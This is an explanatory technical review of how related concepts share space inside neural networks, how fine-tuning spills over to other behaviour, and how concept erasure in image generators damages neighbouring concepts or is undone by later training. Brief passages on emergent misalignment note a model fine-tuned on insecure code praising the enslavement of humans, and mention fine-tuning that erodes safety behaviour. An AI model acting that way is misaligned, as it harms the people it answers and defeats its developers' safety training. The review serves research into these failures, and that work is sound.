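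Related concepts are probably less well separated in real models than in the toy networks. Language models often place related features close together, which is odd if training avoids overlap between concepts that appear together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) investigated this by training a similar network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 words occurred in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had to compress and reconstruct that record.

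With 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters, such as sports terms and people's names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Related words cluster because interference between them can be useful. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so if the direction for "December" also slightly activates "Christmas", the reconstruction improves. Weight decay encourages this because words that share patterns need smaller weights than words that each have a full-length direction of their own. With realistic data, concepts that often appear together do lie close together, especially when the number of dimensions or the size of the weights is limited.

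Training a model twice may help tell the two kinds of sharing apart. Olah and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting point and sample of data. The connections that helped with the task agreed between the two networks, while those caused by interference did not. If this holds for large models, a link between unrelated concepts that appears in many separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of how one of them packed its features. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence. However, Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data influence which features share space, so two models trained on the same text could still make some of the same incidental pairings.

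### How a change to one concept reaches another

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each feature has a direction of length 1, and that later layers measure how strongly feature j is present by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation h:

s_j(h) = ⟨d_j, h⟩.

Now suppose training moves the activation by an amount α along the direction of feature i. The new value is

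s_j(h + αd_i) = ⟨d_j, h⟩ + α⟨d_j, d_i⟩,

so feature j changes by α⟨d_j, d_i⟩. Since both directions have length 1, this is α times their cosine similarity.

Take six features spaced evenly around a circle, 60° apart, and push one of them by α = 1.

| Angle from the pushed feature | Number of features | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (the feature itself) | 1 | +1 |
| 60° | 2 | +0.5 |
| 120° | 2 | −0.5 |
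| 180° | 1 | −1 |

Pushing along one feature's direction in the hexagon changes all six features, and the feature opposite the target falls by as much as the target rises. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement when they trained networks on three pairs of features, where the two members of each pair always appeared together. Six independent features do not form a hexagon. The members of a pair ended up next to each other, so each feature has its partner 60° away on one side and a member of a different pair 60° away on the other. The push raises both neighbors half as much as the target, so the size of the change doesn't show whether two concepts are related.

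These changes may not reach the output. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.5 from each value and then applies ReLU. If the other five features were absent, they all stay at zero after a push of α = 1. With α = 2, the two neighbours rise to 1 before the subtraction and come out at 0.5, so both appear in the output. Negative changes can only weaken or remove features that are already present. A small push can therefore have no visible side effects even when a larger one in the same direction would.

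A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem. In d dimensions, the squared entries of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so they average 1/d. The typical cosine similarity between two random directions is therefore about 1/√d. Activations in Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a push of 1 along one random direction would typically change another feature by only 1/48, or about 0.02. Even among 16,000 random directions, the one closest to the push would usually have a cosine similarity below 0.1 with it.

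A cosine of 0.3 between two features in such a space is therefore very unlikely to come from random placement. This matters when interpreting the measured overlap between features for insecure code and toxic speech. Such a cosine could still come from incidental sharing, because training does not place features at random. A high cosine shows that something in training brought the two directions together, but it does not identify the cause.

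### Interference while a model is learning

Related concepts also interfere with each other while a model is learning them. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this using 1,000 real concepts and their properties from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They gave each concept a made-up name so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew. For example, a model might learn that something with an unfamiliar name, rather than "dog", can run and has four legs.

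The researchers trained the model on each target concept together with 100 others, which were the most similar to it, the least similar, or in between. They then measured how strongly the model favoured the right answers to questions about the target. The model scored 57.5 percent after training with the most similar concepts, 67.2 percent with those in between, and 75.9 percent with the least similar.

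To find out why, they identified a "concept circuit" for each concept, a small set of connections that preserves at least 70 percent of the model's performance on that concept. The circuits of highly related concepts overlapped more than those of weakly related ones. This fits the explanation that related concepts compete for the same parts of the network, but the researchers did not test whether separating the circuits would remove the interference. They studied only two small models, GPT-2 Large and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

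Whether overlap between related concepts is useful depends on the task. It helps a network reconstruct a passage, where "December" is a clue to "Christmas", but makes it harder to remember which of two similar creatures has four legs. Shared structure can also help with learning. In the same study, first learning which categories concepts belong to improved later learning of synonyms and antonyms by 64 percent on the researchers' measure.

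The weakly related concepts interfered least, so the study doesn't support the idea that unrelated concepts are especially likely to disturb each other. But it doesn't rule that idea out, because averages over 100 concepts could hide a few unrelated pairs that interfere strongly, and incidental sharing would produce such pairs.

### From activations to weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, not its activations directly, so the calculation above covers only part of what happens. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a related result for weights. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, where θ is the list of weights. Suppose we fine-tune it on a single example x₁, of length 1, until its output for that example has risen by r. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights only along x₁, so the total change is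 r x₁. The output for any other input x then changes by

r⟨x₁, x⟩.

This has the same form as the result for activations. For a neural network, the gradients of the outputs replace x₁ and x. Each gradient lists how much an output would change if each weight moved slightly. When two inputs have similar gradients, their outputs change together, even if the inputs look completely different to a person.

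The theorem extends this to several fine-tuning examples and a whole population of other inputs. Its central quantity is the tangent-space overlap, γ. Consider all the directions in which the examples can initially push the weights. For each one, measure the average squared change in the model's outputs on the other inputs per unit of movement. The smallest of these values is γ². The result is then

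average squared change on the other inputs ≥ c (γ‖r‖ / σ)²,

where r lists the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, c is a constant, and σ is the most that a unit change in the weights can alter the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. The reasoning is that correcting errors of size ‖r‖ requires the weights to move by at least roughly ‖r‖/σ, and that each unit of movement changes the other outputs by at least γ. Keeping the weights close to their original values therefore cannot prevent spillover if the model still has to fit the new examples.

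The proof assumes that training minimises squared error, that there are few examples compared with the number of weights, and that the weights move so little that the gradients stay almost constant. It also requires γ > 0. If the examples can push the weights in even one direction that doesn't affect the other inputs, then γ = 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee. This becomes more likely as the number of examples grows.

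Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory by training small models on two populations of artificial inputs. They then fine-tuned each model on 32 examples from one population and measured how much its outputs changed on the other. In the main experiment, each population varied mostly along six directions, and the researchers controlled how many of these the two shared. As the number of shared directions rose from zero to six, the average squared change in outputs rose from about 0.003 to 0.16 in a linear model and from 0.006 to 0.15 in a small attention network. Penalizing changes to the weights made them change much less, but outputs on the other population still changed substantially when the overlap was large.

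They suggest that the same mechanism could explain emergent misalignment, but say this still needs testing in real language models. Those models usually train on a different kind of error, often with thousands of examples. More importantly, the theorem concerns only how much the outputs change. It might explain why training on insecure code affects answers to unrelated questions, but not why the new answers praise the enslavement of humans rather than, for example, contain more spelling mistakes.

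*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It measures how much a fine-tuning update overlaps with the weight directions that most affect the model's safe behaviour. Across seven datasets, those that looked harmless but damaged safety had overlap patterns similar to those of openly harmful data, while truly harmless datasets had much less overlap. These results agree with the theory in the cases that matter most, but seven datasets is a small sample, and a correlation between overlap and harm does not show that removing the overlap would prevent the harm.

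### Where the geometry falls short

The calculations above treat each concept as one straight direction, which is not always accurate. Researchers have found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, and Prieto and colleagues reproduced this in their network trained on Wikipedia text. The circle forms because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages of the training data. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent "later in the year". Spillover also depends on what else is in the passage. "December" on its own contributes to "Christmas", but if a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions largely cancel out.

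If a layer merges two concepts and stores only their combined direction, (a + b)/√2, no method that works on that layer alone can remove one concept and keep the other. Other layers may still distinguish them.

Overlap in activations also does not always change behaviour, because a large language model has dozens of layers that can filter out or amplify interference. This may be one reason the similarity of steering directions predicts so little of steering's side effects. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

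## What else changes when a concept is erased from an image generator?

Erasing a concept tends to damage the concepts closest to it. In one case, erasing horses also removed donkeys. Unrelated concepts are sometimes unaffected, but strong or repeated erasure damages them too. Erasure can also fail to remove specific versions of the target or move its colour to another object, and later training can undo the erasure.

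### How erasure works

One approach is to fine-tune the model. The best-known example is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). It needs only the name of the concept, because a frozen copy of the original model supplies the training signal. At each step, the model under edit produces a partly denoised image z_t for a prompt naming the concept c. The frozen copy predicts the noise in z_t twice, once with the prompt and once without. The edited model then learns to make this prediction:

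ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ← ε_θ*(z_t, t) − η [ε_θ*(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ*(z_t, t)].

Here θ* stands for the original weights, θ for the edited ones, and η for the strength of the erasure. The part in square brackets is what the concept's name adds to the prediction, and ESD subtracts it from the prediction made without a prompt. For example, if one number in the predicted noise is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, the new target at η = 1 is 0.2. Image generators normally exaggerate the difference that a prompt makes. After erasure that difference has the opposite sign, so exaggerating it pushes the image away from the concept.

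ESD's formula includes only the target concept. *CRCE* (2025) criticises this because nothing in the training keeps the predictions for other concepts from changing. The word "horse" presumably adds features such as legs and hooves to a prediction, and donkeys need those features too.

The side effects also depend on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, which feed the prompt into the denoising network, while ESD-u changes the rest of that network. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some features of other painters' styles, whereas ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named him. The ESD researchers still recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity, because nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

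The other main approach calculates the new weights directly. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe such a method, UCE, which takes less than a minute. Cross-attention multiplies the encoding of each word by a matrix W. UCE looks for a new W that minimises

Σ_{i∈E} ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖².

The first sum covers the concepts to erase, E. It makes the new matrix treat each one, c_i, as the old matrix treated a replacement, c_i*. An artist's name might become "art", for instance. The second sum keeps the output the same for a list of protected concepts, P. The best W has an exact formula:

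W = (Σ_{i∈E} W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_{i∈E} c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹.

For example, suppose "horse" is encoded as (1, 0) and "donkey" as (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If the only protection is a weak general penalty on changing W, with a weight of 0.1, the edit moves the output for "horse" 91 percent of the way to its replacement and shifts the output for "donkey" by 55 percent of that full distance. Adding "donkey" to the protected list cuts its shift to 7 percent but slightly weakens the erasure, so that "horse" moves only 87 percent of the way.

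Both methods were still in use as baselines in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

### Damage to related concepts

To find out which neighbours suffer, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a test called EraseBench. It contains more than 100 concepts, linked in four ways:

- objects that look alike, such as cat and tiger
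- artists with similar styles, such as Monet and Pissarro
- things that people use or mention together, such as lock and key
- members of the same narrow category, such as goldfish and guppy.

The researchers erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion and generated images of neighbouring concepts, using at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. They then used CLIP to check whether each image showed the intended concept.

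They compared ESD and UCE with three newer methods. MACE combines an edit of the cross-attention weights with LoRA adapters. Receler adds small "eraser" layers and AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the model, and both train against prompts designed to bring the concept back. The table shows how often CLIP still recognised the erased concept in the look-alike category, and how many percentage points the neighbours lost in three of the categories.

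| Method | Erased object still recognised | Loss for look-alike objects | Loss for similar artists | Loss for paired things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 24.5% | 19.1 | 28.7 | 17.9 |
| UCE | 41.8% | 2.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Receler | 8.1% | 19.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| MACE | 15.6% | 18.6 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 20.7 | 41.6 | 23.9 |

In the narrow-category group, accuracy on the neighbours fell from 92 percent to 67 for MACE, 60 for AdvUnlearn and 37 for Receler.

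UCE does the least damage, but it also erases the least. CLIP recognised the target 86.5 percent of the time before erasure, and UCE cut that rate by only about half. Weak erasure doesn't explain all the differences in damage, because MACE removes more of the target than ESD does and damages look-alikes slightly less.

The damage also varies widely between pairs of concepts, which the averages don't show. After UCE erased "goat", the model still produced a recognisable bighorn sheep 96 percent of the time, but an ordinary sheep only 37 percent, down from 99. AdvUnlearn, which does far more damage on average, kept ordinary sheep at 95 percent. A developer therefore can't tell how much erasing one animal will damage another just from knowing that the two are related.

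Erasing a concept can also affect concepts that don't look like it. Erasing "lock" lowered the accuracy for "key" from 98 percent to between 30 and 83 percent, depending on the method. Keys and locks have different shapes, but they often appear together in the training photographs and captions, which is the most likely cause. Erasing "cup" did less harm to "saucer", so this effect also varies between pairs.

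Related concepts that the model can still draw may look worse. After "cat" was erased, a program trained on human ratings scored images of related animals between 72 and 75 for freedom from visible flaws, compared with 88 before. Eleven people who compared images from before and after UCE also tended to prefer the originals. Adding animals such as tigers and panthers to the protected list improved their images, but the model gradually started drawing cats again. The horse and donkey calculation has the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

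Changes other than erasure also spread to related concepts. Research presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 found that altering a model's output for one prompt also affects its output for conceptually similar prompts.

### Do unrelated concepts suffer too?

Amara and colleagues included two unrelated controls, a house and a hot-air balloon. After they erased cats, goats or seals, CLIP recognised the control object in every image of either one, whichever erasure method they used. This is good evidence that erasure affects neighbouring concepts more than unrelated ones, but testing two easy objects can't show that all other unrelated concepts are unaffected.

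The original tests of ESD found more widespread damage. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase each of ten classes separately, including a fish, a dog breed, a golf ball and a parachute, and checked the other nine with an image classifier. Accuracy on those nine fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent on average. Erasing "French horn" did the most harm, lowering accuracy on the other nine from 75.8 to 49.4 percent, although none of them is a musical instrument. The test was strict because the classifier had to pick the right label out of 1,000, but a 26-point loss is still too large to come only from damage to a few closely related classes.

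Stronger erasure did more of this damage. Erasing nudity at η = 1 reduced it by 83 percent and lowered accuracy on the ten object classes by 7 percent. At η = 3 the figures were 88 and 14 percent, and at η = 10 they were 92 and 34 percent. Raising η from 1 to 10 therefore reduced nudity by only 9 more percentage points, while the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects such as chain saws and churches grew by 27 points.

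Erasing many concepts at once has a similar effect. In tests of UCE, Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists and then generated images for everyday captions. They measured quality with FID, a distance between sets of generated and real images, where lower is better. FID rose from 14.5 for the original model to 15.1 with 100 artists erased and 72.4 with 500. With 500 erased, the model could no longer follow ordinary captions well, even though those captions had little to do with the artists.

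*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests. Its dataset, SEE, covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names an object, with or without one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt. Two of the methods have not appeared so far: RECE, which builds on the kind of edit UCE makes, and SPM, which trains small adapters. The table shows the results measured with CLIP; three other vision models gave similar figures.

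| Method | Target and its versions still drawn | Other concepts drawn correctly | Target's attribute on another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

Accuracy on other concepts fell by 25 to 39 points, with the largest losses on concepts close to the target. Erasing "red car" damaged "red bus", for example, and erasing "blue couch" left every method unable to draw a blue chair. But losses on close concepts can't account for the whole drop. An average category has about seven objects, so each target shares its category with about six of the 78 other objects. If accuracy on those six had fallen to zero and nothing else had changed, the average would have fallen by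 only about 7 points.

Erasure must therefore have harmed unrelated objects as well. This may be because SEE pairs every object with the same nine attribute words. An edit that disturbs "red", for example, could harm both "red fork" and "red car", even though forks and cars have little in common. Saha and colleagues didn't test this. Scoring prompts without attributes separately for related and unrelated objects would help to settle it.

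### What erasure leaves behind

Erasing "car" should also remove red cars. In SEE, the target still appeared in between 23 and 35 percent of the images that should not have contained it. The methods worked well on the target's name and close variants, but less well on more distant descriptions. For instance, all of them could suppress "a bird" and still draw a red bird.

Broad categories were even harder to remove. With every method, the model still drew a large pizza after "food" was erased and bicycles after "vehicle" was erased. Prompts for particular vehicles succeeded 96 percent of the time before erasure and between 92 and 95 percent afterwards. In seven of the 11 categories, the success rate stayed above 80 percent for every method. It fell the most in the kitchen and indoor categories, but more than half of those images still showed the erased category.

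Erasing a concept therefore doesn't always affect closely related ones. Erasing "vehicle" hardly changed images of bicycles, while erasing "French horn" distorted unrelated objects. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) blame the practice of specifying a concept by a single keyword. The keyword can be too narrow, because a user can ask for Barack Obama as "the first Black U.S. president" without giving his name. It can also be too broad. The encodings of "man" and "woman" overlap because both involve faces and bodies, so erasing "man" harms "woman" too. The same edit can miss some versions of its target and damage other concepts.

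Erasing all the versions of "couch" or "teddy bear" one after another removed more of the target than erasing them all at once.

### Attributes that move to another object

Erasing an object can also shift its attributes onto other objects. If a model no longer draws couches, the prompt "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" may produce a blue plant. Saha and colleagues found the attribute on the wrong object in 35 percent of Stable Diffusion's images before erasure and in 52 to 61 percent afterwards, so erasure added about 17 to 26 percentage points.

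The group also looked at which parts of the image each word influenced. In one prompt with a wooden bench and a bird, "wooden" applied to the bench before erasure. When the bench disappeared, the word's influence moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. A word's influence can also move when the original object remains. In another example, the model still drew the couch after that concept was erased, but "large" moved from the couch to a doughnut.

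The prompt connects couches and potted plants here, since it mentions both and leaves an adjective without its noun. The two objects are not close in meaning, and nothing here suggests that the model stores them together. Testing each object with a separate prompt would miss this kind of damage.

### When an erased concept returns

Developers often fine-tune a model again after erasing a concept from it, perhaps to add a new style or subject. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that this can bring the erased concept back, even when the new training images don't show it. They call this concept resurgence.

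One experiment erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on 250 generated images of ten other celebrities. Another erased automobiles, ships and birds, then trained the model on images of things such as trout, roses, lobsters and oak trees. Most runs used a LoRA adapter and 1,000 training steps. The table shows how often the model produced the erased concepts when asked for them.

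| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The first five methods all rely on fine-tuning, and most of the concepts they had erased came back. (SalUn had barely erased the objects.) UCE was almost unaffected, even when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights instead of using an adapter.

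The celebrity result involves related concepts, because the new images also showed famous people. The object result is better evidence that unrelated training can undo an erasure, since trout and roses have little to do with automobiles. But the researchers used the same pattern, "a photo of the" plus an object, in both the training and test prompts. Training may have restored the model's normal response to that phrase, and with it the ability to generate automobiles.

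Short training was enough to start bringing erased concepts back. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 1,000 training steps on only 50 images brought them back in 16 percent of cases, and 20 steps on 250 images brought them back in 12 percent. More images and more steps both increased the rate. Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence clearly worse for ESD but not for the other six methods.

Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase several objects, including automobiles, from a model and fine-tuned it on other things. In the most striking example, the model then produced an automobile when given the prompt "a photo of an airplane". Such results were rare. Across 2,000 prompts for objects that the model was supposed to keep, the average rate at which erased objects appeared was never above 0.8 percent, and it was zero for three of the seven methods. The researchers describe the airplane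 prompt as completely unrelated to the erased concept, but aeroplanes and automobiles are both vehicles with wheels and metal bodies. An automobile in a picture of a rose would have been stronger evidence of a link between unrelated concepts.

To explain resurgence, they analyse a simple model that predicts the noise ε as W x_t, where x_t = √α_t x_0 + √(1−α_t) ε is an image x_0 mixed with that noise. Erasure is perfect when the model's output has no component in the erased concept's subspace C. This condition is written P_C W = 0, where P_C keeps only the part of a vector that lies in C. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap with C.

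The gradient of the squared error is 2(WΣ_t − √(1−α_t) I), where Σ_t is the covariance of x_t and I is the identity matrix. Its part in C is −2√(1−α_t) P_C, which is nonzero whenever there is noise, so training starts to change the erased part of the weights. However, this expression doesn't depend on the new images. If the new images contain no trace of the erased concept, the model learns to remove anything in C as noise, which is different from learning to draw the concept again. The analysis therefore explains why an erasure is unstable, but not why the automobile comes back.

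A simpler explanation is that erasure often blocks the usual route to a concept but leaves the rest of the model's knowledge of it intact. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), brief training on images of Van Gogh's style restored the style after erasure by several methods, including UCE. This gives the explanation some support, but it is weaker evidence than recovery from unrelated images because the model might have learned the style afresh. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites experiments by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content for every method they examined. UCE's near-immunity may therefore depend on the particular tests.

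An erased concept may even return without further training. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) points out that a prompt that looks safe in a first test can still produce the concept when the random starting noise is different. A small test can miss such cases, just as it can miss the occasional nude from the oil-painting prompt.

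## Can an entangled concept be removed cleanly?

Wang and colleagues compared 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that none reliably removed its targets while leaving the closest concepts mostly intact. They argue that this is unavoidable because thoroughly erasing one concept must disturb any other that overlaps with it inside the model. Their experiments show a trade-off, but their proof that it is inevitable has gaps. A separate experiment with language models gives better evidence that overlap causes some of the damage.

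### The entanglement coefficient

The argument treats a concept as a region of activation space. To map the region for "horse", take every prompt whose image shows a horse and record the activation at one layer and one denoising step. These points have no volume, so each gets a ball of radius ρ around it. The entanglement coefficient κ (kappa) is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

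κ = vol(target's region ∩ other concepts' regions) / vol(target's region).

At κ = 0 the target shares nothing, and at κ = 1 other concepts cover its whole region.

Nobody can compute such volumes in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers use the share of the target's activations that lie close to a neighbour's as an estimate. Besides the 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle, they found 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear and 0.77 for cat. To choose the neighbours, they started with ten plausible candidates per target and kept those whose average activations were closest to the target's.

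This procedure mostly selected examples of the target itself. All five neighbours of "dog" are kinds of dog, and mares, which are horses, alone cover 0.78 of the horse region. Donkeys cover 0.41, zebras 0.30 and mules 0.22. If only these three counted, the value for horse would be at least 0.41 but could be well below 0.81. A high κ can therefore simply mean that the target has many subtypes, which a thorough erasure should remove.

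### The trade-off theorem

The theorem links κ to three other quantities:

- ε (epsilon) measures what is left of the target. After erasure, no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε.
- γ (gamma) measures the disturbance to everything else. It limits how far, on average, the erasure moves the activations for prompts about other concepts.
- L measures how sensitive the images are to the activations. Moving an activation by a distance r changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most L × r.

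The result is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L.

Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 by comparing the images from many pairs of similar and dissimilar prompts. With ε = 0.05, the smallest possible γ is then 4.4 for horse and 1.5 for castle.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before erasure. After erasure, it produces one with probability at most ε, a drop of at least 1 − ε. Moving the activation a distance r changes this probability by at most L × r, so erasure must have moved the activation by at least Δ = (1 − ε)/L.

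Some activations for other concepts, such as donkeys, lie inside the horse region. An erasure that moves every activation in that region by at least Δ also moves those.

Finally, suppose at least a fraction κ of prompts about other concepts are in the overlap. Each of these moves by at least Δ, so the average movement is at least κΔ, which gives the formula.

### Gaps in the proof

The second step assumes much of what the theorem is meant to prove. The activations of prompts that used to produce horses have to move, or those prompts would still produce horses. But robust erasure doesn't require a donkey prompt's activation to move at all, because that prompt wasn't producing a horse. Wang and colleagues assume a minimum displacement for activations in the target's region and extend it to the surrounding balls, arguing that displacement varies continuously, but a continuous quantity can shrink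 to zero over that distance.

An invented example shows the problem. The activation is a single number, which is 0 for horse prompts and 10 for donkey prompts. The probability of drawing a horse is 1 at 0 and falls by 0.1 per unit in both directions, reaching zero at −10 and 10. The probability of drawing a donkey is 1 at 10 and falls at the same rate in both directions, so L is 0.1. An erasure then moves the horse prompts to −10 and leaves the donkey prompts at 10. No prompt produces a horse any more, and the average disturbance to donkeys is 0.

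With ρ = 10, however, the horse region runs from −10 to 10 and the donkey region from 0 to 20. Half of the horse region is shared, so κ = 0.5, and the theorem requires a disturbance of at least 0.5 × 1/0.1 = 5. The example satisfies all of the theorem's stated assumptions, and only the extension to the surrounding balls fails. The proof therefore doesn't rule out clean erasure in a real generator, although the example doesn't show that it is possible.

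The third step conflates κ, a share of the horse region, with γ, an average over all other concepts. The test vocabulary contains 64 concepts besides "horse", and only seven of them count as its neighbours. Even if every prompt for those seven landed in the overlap, they would make up 11 percent of the prompts, not 81 percent. The step requires an assumption, stated in the appendix as "mass-volume regularity", that can't hold for a vocabulary like this one.

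In the group's own measurements, erasing "horse" with STEREO, the most thorough of the fine-tuning methods, moved activations for related concepts by about 9.0 and those for unrelated controls by 2.1. If the seven neighbours moved as much as the related concepts, and the other 57 concepts as much as the controls, the average would be 2.9. With L = 0.174 and STEREO's measured leakage, the formula gives a minimum of about 4.3. The true L may be larger than this estimate, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. But a bound for neighbours alone would fit these measurements better than one for all other concepts.

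Even a correct bound on movement would not prove visible damage, because L sets a maximum on how much an image can change for a given movement, but no minimum. A donkey's activation could move a long way and the model could still draw a good donkey, so only experiments can show whether the pictures get worse.

### How much the fitted constant proves

To test the formula, Wang and colleagues measured how far five fine-tuning methods moved the activations of each target's neighbours. With STEREO, the average movement was 75.9 for castle, 234.2 for cat, 233.4 for horse, 240.9 for bear and 257.0 for dog. (These numbers are larger than the 9.0 above because they come from a different layer and aren't averaged over the image.) The researchers then calculated the value of L that would make the two sides of the formula equal for each target.

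L can be chosen to fit any single measurement, so the evidence is that nearly the same L fits all five targets. For STEREO, L ranges from 0.0032 to 0.0035, a spread of 7.8 percent, compared with 24 to 57 percent for the other four methods. Most of this evidence comes from castle, because the four animals have similar values of κ and similar movements.

Another problem is that the κ values come from a middle layer of the network, while the movements come from a later one. Wang and colleagues also estimated κ at that later layer, where it is 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat, 0.61 for horse, 0.76 for dog and 0.91 for bear. Repeating the calculation with these estimates gives values of L between 0.0015 and 0.0050, a spread of about 112 percent. The rank correlation between κ and movement also drops from 0.90 to 0.60. The near-constant L therefore depends on combining measurements from two layers,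 which makes it weak support for the theorem.

### Thirteen methods compared

The comparison doesn't depend on the proof. Wang and colleagues used each method to erase dog, bear, horse, cat and castle, one at a time. CLIP then assigned every generated image to one of 65 concepts. In the table, "target erased" is the share of images prompted with the target's name that CLIP assigned to a different concept. The other two columns give accuracy on neighbours and on unrelated controls as a percentage of its value before erasure.

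| Method | Target erased | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron (no castle) | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
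| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

No method scored both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbouring concepts, not even CPE, TRUST and SAFREE, which were all designed to limit damage to other concepts.

STEREO searches for artificial words that bring the target back, then suppresses the whole set of directions those words span. This makes the erasure hard to get around. With indirect prompts, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack, the target appeared in only 3.5 percent of images, compared with 58.7 percent before erasure. However, the model lost more than four fifths of its accuracy on neighbours. SEOT, which only adjusts the encoding of the prompt during generation, kept most of the neighbours, but the target returned in 24.5 percent of images from indirect prompts.

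TRUST came closest to passing both thresholds. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) describes how it identifies the neurons that matter most for the target and fine-tunes only those, while reducing how strongly the model's noise prediction depends on them. TRUST missed the neighbour threshold of 80 by 3.6 points, but its scores varied by more than that between targets, so the exact cut-off is not very meaningful. UCE preserved neighbours best, even without a list of protected concepts.

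Some methods did pass both thresholds on individual targets. SEOT erased "castle" with a score of 98.0 and kept 98.2 percent of the accuracy on its neighbours, which include palaces and cathedrals. AdvUnlearn also passed on castle, with an erasure score of 100 and 83.1 percent of neighbour accuracy kept. In an additional test, ESD passed on "snake", but the neighbours there were pythons, cobras and other snakes. A model that still draws cobras has not lost the concept of a snake, so castle is the only convincing case on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

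Damage tended to rise with κ. STEREO preserved 32.0 percent of accuracy on neighbours for castle, 27.6 for cat, 14.7 for horse, 13.8 for bear and 1.8 for dog. The figure for dog is misleading because its neighbours are all dogs. Cat is better evidence, since four of its five neighbours (lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah) are other species. Overlap doesn't explain all the damage, since STEREO badly damaged castle's neighbours even though κ was low and other methods spared them.

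The group then added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, and tested four methods on them. Averaged over those methods, neighbour preservation fell from 65.0 for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8 for car (κ = 0.83), a small drop for such a large difference in overlap. STEREO alone shows a clearer pattern, with a rank correlation of about −0.81 between κ and preservation over all ten targets. But ten targets are still few, and most of the added ones have their own subtypes as neighbours.

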